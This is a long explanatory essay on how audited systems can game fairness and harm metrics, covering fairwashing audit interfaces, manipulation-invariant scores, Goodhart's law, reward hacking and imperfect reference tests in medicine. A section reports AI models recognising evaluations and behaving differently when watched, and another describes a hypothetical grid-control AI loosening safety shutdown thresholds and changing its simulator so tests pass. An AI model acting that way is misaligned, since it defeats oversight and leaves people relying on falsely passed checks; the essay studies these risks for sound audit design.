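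As the number of cases grew, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero for smiles, but not for another facial feature or for either of the models that predicted employment. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest vendor's model makes few mistakes and the examiner can be strict. Judging job applicants is much harder, and the examiner would have to allow for so many honest mistakes that a dishonest vendor could probably hide substantial unfairness among them.

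The method also detects nothing if the examiner's own labels have equal approval rates across groups, because altering the answers towards parity then tends to bring them closer to the labels.

Biased labels cause a different problem, because the method depends on honest systems agreeing closely with the labels. The fair screen described earlier disagreed with a prejudiced panel on 20 of 200 applicants, or 10%. An examiner who used that panel's verdicts as private labels and tolerated 5% disagreement would accuse the fair screen of dishonesty and accept the screen that copied the panel as honest.

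### Changes after the audit

A platform can also answer honestly during an audit and change its system afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the platform must keep giving the same answers to the audited cases, because the examiner could ask about them again.

How much this restricts the platform depends on how flexible its models are. If a system uses a simple cut-off on one test score, its decision about one applicant reveals its decisions about many others. If a model can fit any pattern of decisions, the ones an examiner checks don't constrain the rest. Suppose an examiner checks 500 people in each of two groups of 5,000 and finds equal approval rates. Such a model could keep those 1,000 decisions, approve everyone else in one group and reject everyone else in the other, leaving a gap of 90 percentage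 points between the groups' overall approval rates.

For models this flexible, Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing cases gives better protection than picking them at random. In their experiments with less extreme models, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit robustly. A company would rarely make such a drastic change, because it wants its system to remain useful. Still, asking about the same cases again cannot reveal such a change, so a follow-up audit needs new cases. Godinot and colleagues also think regulators should have more access to a model than the ability to send it questions.

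### Cross-checking the audit interface

Platforms often give examiners a special interface for sending test cases, so the company being examined controls what the examiner sees. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) argues that if the company alters this interface, an examiner with no other source of information cannot tell whether the system behind it is fair.

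They propose comparing the interface with a source that the platform cannot easily alter for the examiner alone, such as its public website. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers made a similar comparison and found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what its users could see.

The two sources need not match perfectly. For example, a recruitment company's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public application form accepts only a CV. The examiner could guess applicants' gender from their first names. A rule based mainly on the last letter was right for 94.2% of the French names in the study. Wrong guesses will produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the examiner has to work out how many to expect.

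Let p be the share of cases that the examiner matches correctly and g the share of answers that the platform has altered. The expected share of mismatches is

gp + (1 − g)(1 − p)

If an honest platform's answer matches in each cross-check with probability p = 0.942, then 127 cross-checks would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and more than 12 would be suspicious at the usual 5% significance level. A platform that had altered 32% of the answers would produce about 43 mismatches on average.

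One test of the method used a simulated platform that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The platform's real system gave women positive predictions at 24% of the rate for men. The platform could pass an audit requiring 80% by changing about a third of women's negative predictions to positive on the audit interface. An examiner who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks had a 70% chance of detecting the changes.

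That detection rate is lower than the formula suggests, since 43 mismatches would be almost impossible to miss. One possible reason is that changing a third of women's negative predictions affects a much smaller share of all predictions. With about 340 cross-checks, the detection rate reached 100%, but fewer queries were left for measuring fairness, which made the fairness estimate less precise.

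The examiner must also estimate p without the platform's help. If the platform persuaded the examiner that name-matching works only 66% of the time, 43 mismatches would seem normal.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues keep the test for manipulation separate from the test for fairness, because a platform can be unfair without hiding it, and concealment may call for a different legal response. Passing the cross-check shows that the two sources are consistent, but both could be equally misleading if the platform can also recognise the examiner on its public website.

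### Choosing which version to show

An examiner who sees the real system may still get a misleading score if the platform can choose between versions of an item that mean the same thing but score differently. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in recommendation systems that regulators check for content harmful to children. Suppose the same harmful video can appear with two captions, and an automated detector scores it at 0.95 with one and 0.15 with the other. If the regulator looks at the average score, the platform can improve its result by showing only the lower-scoring version, although children see just as much harmful content.

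Burnat and Davidson call a score manipulation invariant if it stays the same when a platform swaps one version for another with the same meaning. To achieve this, the examiner publishes a list of which versions count as equivalent, sorts them into classes, and gives every version the highest score in its class. Both versions of the video would then score 0.95, so the platform would gain nothing by switching captions.

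Giving every version the class average would also remove the advantage of switching, but it would lower the score of the version the detector had already identified as dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the class maximum is the least strict rule that scores equivalent versions equally and never lowers a score.

The rule also lets the examiner calculate a limit on the true amount of harm, which Burnat and Davidson call a certificate. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful and M the average score under the class-maximum rule. Let α be the coverage, meaning the lowest class maximum among the harmful classes. Every harmful recommendation scores at least α and no recommendation scores below 0, so M is at least αH. Therefore

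H ≤ M / α

In Burnat and Davidson's main example, the regulator accepts an average score of up to 0.20, which they call the audit budget. The three harmful classes have maximum scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so coverage is 0.85. At most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of the recommendations can then be harmful.

If the regulator scores each version directly, coverage is only 0.10, the lowest score the detector gives any harmful version. The limit becomes 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of recommendations, which rules nothing out.

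The table compares the rules at the same audit budget. The last column shows the share of harmful recommendations when a simulated platform does whatever benefits it most while still passing the audit.

| Scoring rule | Coverage | Limit on harmful share | Harmful share in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own score | 0.10 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Class average | 0.475 | 0.421 | 14.6% |
| Class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 7.4% |

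With direct scoring, the platform passes the audit while recommending only harmful content. The pattern was similar in 500 randomly generated examples, where the harmful share averaged 100% with direct scoring and 11.6% with the class maximum. Burnat and Davidson used hypothetical scores and platform incentives, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is on real platforms.

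The certificate is useful only if the detector recognises at least one version of each kind of harmful content. If the highest score in some harmful class is 0.05, the limit is 0.20/0.05 = 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend leaving such a class out of the overall limit and reporting it as uncertified until the detector improves.

Deciding which versions are equivalent also takes judgement. A chain of small rewordings can connect two posts with different meanings, so a harmless post might be given the score of a harmful one. But splitting classes too finely can make the certificate useless. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, treating two versions of a harmful item as separate classes reduced coverage from 0.85 to 0.10.

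A platform can keep harm across all users under the limit and still treat one group unfairly. If a minority makes up 10% of users and receives 10% of the recommendations, all of those recommendations could be harmful while the overall share stayed well below 23.5%. To rule this out, the regulator would need to calculate a separate limit for each group.

An evaluator could also make political tests harder to game by writing several versions of each pair of prompts and counting the least even-handed result. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the wording of a request had a large effect on where a model's neutral passages fell, so a developer that could choose the wording might be able to improve its score.

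### Average agreement and the error bound

The limit above assumes that the examiner knows which versions are harmful. If some labels are wrong, Burnat and Davidson add an error term:

H ≤ M / α + η

Here η is the largest share of recommendations that could have the wrong label, whatever the platform chooses to show.

An examiner can't safely estimate η from how well annotators agree, for instance by treating a kappa of 0.82 as an error rate of 0.18. Kappa isn't a percentage and, more importantly, the platform decides how often each version appears. Suppose the examiner labels 100 versions as harmless and is right about 98 of them. The average error rate is 2%, but if the platform shows only the other two versions, all of its recommendations have the wrong label. An average over all versions is a good guide only if the platform shows them about equally often, and a platform that wants to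 pass the audit has a reason not to.

The examiner therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate for each version. With coverage of 0.90, an audit budget of 0.20 and at most an 18% chance of a wrong label for each version, the expected harmful share is at most 0.20/0.90 + 0.18 = 0.402. Without labelling errors, it would be at most 0.222.

Burnat and Davidson suggest collecting at least three independent annotations of each version, which they estimate would take about an hour for a class of 20 versions. But three are too few to put a useful limit on the error rate. Even if all three match the published label, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 63%. Fifteen matching annotations per version would reduce it to about 18%, but would take roughly five hours for the same class.

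### Limits of the certificate

The certificate covers only the choice between versions on a published list. Burnat and Davidson leave out platforms that create new kinds of versions, tamper with the labels, or fool the detector in other ways. They also leave out sampling error, manipulation by users, and harmful content that moves to another platform.

They discuss lobbying over the list only briefly. Adding genuinely equivalent versions wouldn't help the platform, since an extra version can raise a class's maximum but never lower it. But the platform could persuade the regulator to group harmful content with harmless content, which would make some labels wrong and increase the error term.

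The certificate also assumes that the examiner can see what the platform really recommends. A platform that showed the examiner a different system could pass under any scoring rule, so the examiner would need to check what they see against an independent source. Burnat and Davidson have not yet tried their method on a real platform, and they suggest reanalysing a published audit as a next step.

### Models that recognise tests

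An AI model may recognise a test even if its developer does not intend to game it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had taken the situation for a test and let this influence a significant choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

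Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling AI agents they were being evaluated had no significant effect on their performance in safety tests. Telling them what the test was measuring had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

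These results are a reason to be cautious about fixed public reference sets. A model may have been trained on the questions and on explanations of what they are meant to measure. It might then be more even-handed on a published set of political prompts than in ordinary conversations, without anyone at the company planning it. An evaluator could check by writing new questions that resemble real users' requests and seeing whether the model scores as well on them.

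## What optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

A company will probably use agreement scores to buy the highest-scoring hiring screen, not just to describe the screens on the market. Vendors will probably train their screens to raise their scores. Once this happens, a score that tracked fairness reasonably well among existing screens can stop tracking it.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy, writing in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the wording to Keith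 Hoskin. Neither version explains why the link breaks or how much pressure it takes.

### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is mostly due to luck. Suppose a company tests 100 screens on 1,000 applications, and each screen would agree with the panel 90% of the time in the long run. If the screens make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 92.4% by chance and fall back to about 90% on new applications. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal.

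In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and goal changes at high scores. The panel in the earlier example wrongly rejected 20 of 200 applicants, so a screen that made no mistakes would agree with it in 90% of cases. Among mediocre screens, closer agreement usually means better judgement. But a screen can exceed 90% agreement only by sharing some of the panel's mistakes.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't improve it. Likewise, a developer might notice that its chatbot's most even-handed replies resemble its model drafts, and train the chatbot to copy the drafts' layout. The replies would then match the drafts more closely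 but could be as slanted as before.

The adversarial kind involves other people with goals of their own, such as a vendor that stores the panel's answers to the audit set. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

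*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to handle, because an evaluator can correct for the expected amount of luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the target can change suddenly.

### How much of a high score is real

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model:

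M = G + ξ

M is a system's score, G is how well it does on the real goal, and ξ is the error, meaning everything else that affects the score.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed. If a system scores m points above average, its expected advantage on the real goal is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

When the two variances are equal, only half of the observed advantage is likely to be real, so a system that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average. The fraction that is real is also the square of the correlation between M and G, so at a correlation of 0.9 about 81% of the advantage is real.

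The system with the highest score is still the best choice if the scores are equally reliable. If they aren't, correcting for error can change the ranking. For example, screen A might score 12 points above average on a small test, where the error has the same variance as the goal. Screen B might score 10 points above average on a large test, where the error has a ninth of the goal's variance. Their expected real advantages are 6 and 9 points, so the company should buy screen B.

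Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the model to cases where the goal and the error are related. If they have variances a and b and covariance c, the fraction becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The formal result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If the score and the goal are jointly normally distributed, the expected value of the goal changes linearly with the score, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. So if the two start out positively correlated, choosing systems with higher scores never makes the expected result worse, however strict the selection.

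Among the top few systems, the correlation between the score and the goal weakens, so the score hardly helps to tell which is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign form of Goodhart's law, because optimising the score still improves performance on the goal.

### Thick tails

Extreme errors are very rare if errors follow a normal distribution. They are much more common if errors follow a thick-tailed distribution, such as a power law, and the highest scores may then come mostly from extreme errors.

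El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy doesn't improve the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They show that, if the proxy's error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the shapes of the distributions of the goal and the error.

| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
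| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score becomes a better guide |

The third row is the strong form. For example, suppose that G is between 0 and 1, that the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x⁵, and that the company considers only systems scoring at least 6. A system with G = 0 needs an error of at least 6 to pass. Errors that large average 8, so its average score is 8. A system with G = 1 needs an error of at least 5. Those errors average 6.7, so its average score is 7.7. Among the systems that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

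If the proxy's error is independent of the goal, a better system is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, whatever the threshold. The selected systems are therefore no worse on average than systems picked at random, and overly strict selection can at most lose the benefit of selecting.

That reassurance no longer holds if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where worse systems have thicker-tailed errors, and the average result gets worse without limit as selection tightens. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. Some dependence is likely with fairness, because a system can agree very closely with a prejudiced panel by sharing its prejudice.

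El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 49% (the formula gives 48.4%). At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

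These figures assume a power-law error that is independent of the goal, and a goal spread evenly over a limited range. With normally distributed errors, the score stays informative down to roughly the top 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and the top one in 50 billion at 0.99. Even in the thick-tailed case, the rule is only a rough guide because it leaves out a factor that depends on how thick the tail is. For the 1/x⁵ error above, including that factor would change 14% to 20%. If the goal also has a thick tail, the harm can start much later. In one example, it starts around the top one in four million, when the rule would suggest one in 256.

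They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest estimate had an actual satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the version with the highest estimate can perform badly even when the correlation is high.

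*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the goal. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. With a hiring screen, the company probably can't predict such a point either, but it can look for one by re-examining some of the decisions made by the highest-scoring screens.

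### Proxies that are always safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that is safe no matter how hard anyone optimises it. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true goal. If no such pair exists, an improvement on the proxy can never make the true result worse.

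"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is to clean it or not. Leaving out the kitchen can then give two policies the same score when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

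The proxy that was safe becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives the first policy a score of 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 clean room from the first and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. When all random policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or rate them all the same. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are available.

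With a finite list of policies, some other unhackable proxy always exists. So a company that chooses among a few finished screens could in principle have one, while a vendor that adjusts a model continuously probably couldn't. But agreement need not be that proxy, and it wasn't in the earlier example with three screens.

Skalse and colleagues say the definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues an excellent policy nobody would have found anyway. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to reward hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a proxy led to it in five of nine settings.

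### Staying close to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a weaker requirement. It notes that people usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, but everyone on the slip roads was stuck.

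They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under some base policy, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version.

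This requirement is enough to prove a limit on how badly things can go. Let ΔM be the new policy's improvement on the proxy and ΔG its improvement on the true reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. Then

ΔG ≥ (1/r) × [ΔM − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D is the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the base policy did, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1. A policy that behaves identically to the base policy has a D of 0. One that spends half its time on an action the base policy took 5% of the time has a D of about 4.3.

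Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If D is 4.3, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.11, and above about 5.3 no improvement is guaranteed. The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never did.

This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this can't guarantee a gain, since the base policy itself may score best on that measure. But it rules out doing worse than the base policy, provided the penalty is as large as the theorem requires.

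They tested the idea in five settings. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
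| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty always made the true reward lower than the base policy's. With the penalty, the true reward improved in all five settings, though only slightly in the pandemic and chatbot settings.

The result also depends on what the penalty measures. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step was very similar to what the base policy did, but it eventually produced dangerous glucose levels. A penalty on differences in the situations the patient ended up in improved on the base policy, while a penalty on differences between individual decisions did not.

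These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each method, the table shows the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but using it requires knowing r. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

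Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much information a proxy contains about what its designer wants. They prove that for any limit on this information, however small, some proxy within the limit can produce better results than the best policy chosen without any information, if the agent optimises the proxy only gently. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

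The same paper argues that a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy for outcomes would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contained an impractically large amount of information. For example, an AI system that manages an electricity grid might be rewarded for reducing outages. It could reduce them by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it could change the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. An incompetent system would be unlikely to do either.

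The catastrophe result depends on strong assumptions, including that learning how good one kind of outcome is reveals nothing about other kinds. Goldilocks' Law needs weaker assumptions, but it proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist and gives no method for finding them. For fairness scores, the law fits the common-sense view that a crude test can be useful for rejecting terrible systems even if it can't identify the best one.

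### Work that the score doesn't reward

An error-free score can also do harm if it measures only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

In their model, an employer benefits from several tasks but observes only imperfect signals of the effort a worker puts into each. The worker chooses how to divide that effort, and the burden on the worker depends on the total. A bonus for one task therefore makes the others less attractive, even if the worker doesn't dislike them.

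Suppose a vendor can spend its time matching the panel's verdicts (t₁ hours) or looking for qualified people the panel missed (t₂ hours), and the value to the company is √(t₁ × t₂). With 50 hours on each, the value is 50. A bonus for agreement might lead the vendor to spend 90 hours on matching and 10 on the search, which reduces the value to 30. If the bonus also persuades the vendor to work 125 hours instead of 100, with 120 of them on matching, its score is better but the value to the company falls to about 24.

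Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the bonus for the measurable one should be. This assumes the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus, which is more plausible for a committed teacher than for a software vendor trying to cut costs.

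They also find that an employer should divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. A company could pay its vendor partly for agreement and pay a separate reviewer a fixed fee to re-examine rejected applications. The reviewer would then have no reason to neglect that work.

### Scores that can't exceed 100%

Many of the results above concern scores that can rise without limit, but percent agreement can't exceed 100%. If the real goal is also a percentage, such as the share of correct decisions, agreement and the goal can't differ by more than 100 points. This rules out infinite harm and an error that follows a power law, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's limits of 49% and 14% don't apply directly.

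The cap also shows that optimisation leads to a copy of the panel, including its mistakes. If the panel is wrong on a share e of cases and the screen disagrees with it on a share d, the screen's error rate must be between |e − d| and e + d. The table shows this range when the panel is wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| Agreement with the panel | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
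|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

This limit, like the harm certificate for recommendation systems, holds however hard anyone optimises the score. Raising agreement from 90% to 100% rules out the worst screens but also the perfect one. But the limit doesn't constrain who suffers from the mistakes, which all fell on group B in the earlier example.

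It also covers only the cases in the audit set, and only scores for which 100% means copying the reference. Very different sets of answers can earn a perfect SNSR or even-handedness score, so the cap on those scores doesn't show which set optimisation will produce.

Luck matters less when agreement is near 100%, because scores vary less by chance. If 100 screens would each agree with the panel 99% of the time in the long run, the best would score about 99.8% on 1,000 applications. Luck would add less than one percentage point, compared with more than two if the long-run rate were 90%.

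Skalse and colleagues' result still applies because it doesn't depend on unlimited scores. Agreement and correctness are both averages over individual decisions, and they rank policies differently whenever the panel has made a mistake. But the proof relies on such averages, so it doesn't directly cover a target like the gap in error rates between two groups.

Laidlaw and colleagues' approach also applies here, and it makes the starting policy important. In the earlier example, training a screen to copy the panel would raise its accuracy from 50% to 90% if it had decided at random, but would lower the accuracy of a careful screen from 98% to 90%. Yet agreement is positively correlated with correctness under both starting policies, at 0.8 for the random screen and about 0.35 for the careful one (if its mistakes are spread evenly). Medicine has a similar problem, the surrogate paradox, in which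 a treatment improves a surrogate endpoint but harms patients.

To use the theorem, the company would have to estimate this correlation by checking some decisions against a better reference than the panel. It would also need a base policy it was happy with, because the guarantee only rules out doing worse than that policy. If the base policy is the prejudiced panel, an equally prejudiced screen can satisfy the guarantee.

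Goldilocks' Law suggests that stopping early could help, for instance if a screen learns what makes applicants suitable before it learns the panel's odd exceptions. But a prejudice can be a simple pattern too. If the screen learned it first, stopping early would keep the prejudice and leave out some of the good judgement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies with or without a cap, because it depends only on which work the score leaves out. The company may be able to reduce the problem by setting a pass mark instead of paying for every extra point of agreement. Once a vendor has passed, it gains nothing by spending more hours on matching, but it will spend those hours looking for overlooked applicants only if it has another reason to.

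## What medicine learned from imperfect references and surrogates

Medical researchers have worked for decades on two of the hiring company's problems. They often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older test that makes mistakes. They also often judge a treatment by a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters to patients would take years to observe.

### A perfect test that looks bad

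A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a study are ill, and the reference test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The test is positive for 80 of the ill people and 45 of the healthy ones, or 125 in all. The other 875 test negative, including 20 who are ill.

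If researchers use this reference to judge a new test that is always correct, the new test will be positive for only 80 of the 125 people with a positive reference result, so its sensitivity will appear to be 64%. It will be negative for 855 of the other 875, so its specificity will appear to be 97.7%. The table compares this test with two worse ones.

| New test | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
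|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 64% | 97.7% |
| Copies the reference | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| As accurate as the reference, but with independent mistakes | 80% | 95% | 53% | 93.3% |

The second and third tests are equally accurate. Sharing the reference's mistakes makes one appear perfect, while the other appears to miss almost half of the ill people. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where an imperfect reference severely distorted the apparent difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A company is in that position when it compares a screen trained on the panel's verdicts with one built some other way.

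The size of the distortion also depends on how common the illness is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill, the perfect test would have an apparent sensitivity of 14%, because most of the reference's positive results would be false. If 500 were ill, the test's apparent sensitivity would be 94%.

Researchers who know the reference's error rates can correct for them. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives a formula for the true number of ill people, which simplifies to

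(N × Sp − negatives) / (Se + Sp − 1)

N is the number of people in the study, and Se and Sp are the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the example, this gives (950 − 875)/0.75 = 100, which is correct. But small errors in the inputs change the answer a lot. Researchers who thought the specificity was 97% would calculate that 123 people were ill, and those who thought it was 90% would calculate 36.

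It therefore makes sense to try a range of error rates. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans for signs of stroke, repeated the correction 50,000 times with different plausible error rates for the radiologists who supplied the reference. The researchers discarded any combination that implied a negative number of patients, and treated the share discarded as evidence about whether their assumptions fitted the data.

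### Percent agreement instead of sensitivity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sale of diagnostic tests. Its guidance restricts what a manufacturer should call these numbers.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses "reference standard" more narrowly than the earlier sections do, to mean the best available method of establishing whether someone has a condition. Manufacturers who compare a new test with such a standard may report sensitivity and specificity. If they compare it with anything else, such as an older test on the market, they should report positive and negative percent agreement instead.

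Positive and negative percent agreement are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity. Positive percent agreement is the share of people with a positive result on the comparison test who are also positive on the new one, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negative results. The perfect test in the example would have a positive percent agreement of 64%. That figure correctly describes how the two tests compare, but calling it "64% sensitivity" would wrongly imply that the perfect test misses more than a third of ill people.

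The FDA warns that agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the comparison test, but can also be poor because the new test is worse. It says there is "no statistical solution" for finding out which, so the company developing the test needs further evidence about who is ill.

The FDA also discourages manufacturers from relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with a comparison test on 96.5% of 572 people, but positive agreement is 67.8% for one and 97.6% for the other. Even positive and negative agreement depend on who is in the study. In another example, adding healthy people until the share with the condition fell from 23% to 7% lowered positive agreement from 91% to 77%, although neither test had become less accurate.

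These rules would be easy to adopt in fairness testing. In the earlier hiring example, the screen that accepted every qualified person had an apparent false positive rate of 29% in group B. In the FDA's terms, it had 71% negative agreement with the panel, a description that doesn't imply the screen made the mistakes.

### Re-testing only the disagreements

The FDA advises against using what it calls discrepant resolution to estimate a test's accuracy. In this method, when a new test and the reference standard disagree about a person, researchers use a third, better test to find out which result was right, and correct the table accordingly.

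The FDA's example has 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition.

| New test | Comparison test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests disagree on nine people. Re-testing them shows that the new test was right about eight and the comparison test about one. If the researchers correct the comparison test's eight mistakes and assume that both tests were right whenever they agreed, the new test seems to find 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 98%. In fact it finds 44 of 51, or 86%.

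The difference comes mainly from the six people in the last row who have the condition but tested negative on both tests. Because their two results agree, nobody re-tests them.

The procedure can also only raise agreement, because a re-test may turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even flipping a coin for each of the nine people, instead of re-testing them, would raise overall agreement from 96% to about 98% on average.

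A test that copies the comparison test would produce no disagreements to resolve, so it would keep its perfect score. A company would have the same problem if it re-examined only the applications on which its screen and its panel disagreed. It could learn which of the two was right more often in those cases, but it would never look at the qualified people whom both had rejected.

Researchers can avoid the bias by also re-testing a random sample of the people on whom the tests agree. In the example, re-testing a third of the 171 people in the last row would find about two of the six missed cases, and multiplying by three would give roughly the right total. The estimate would be imprecise, since the sample would have about an 8% chance of containing none of the six.

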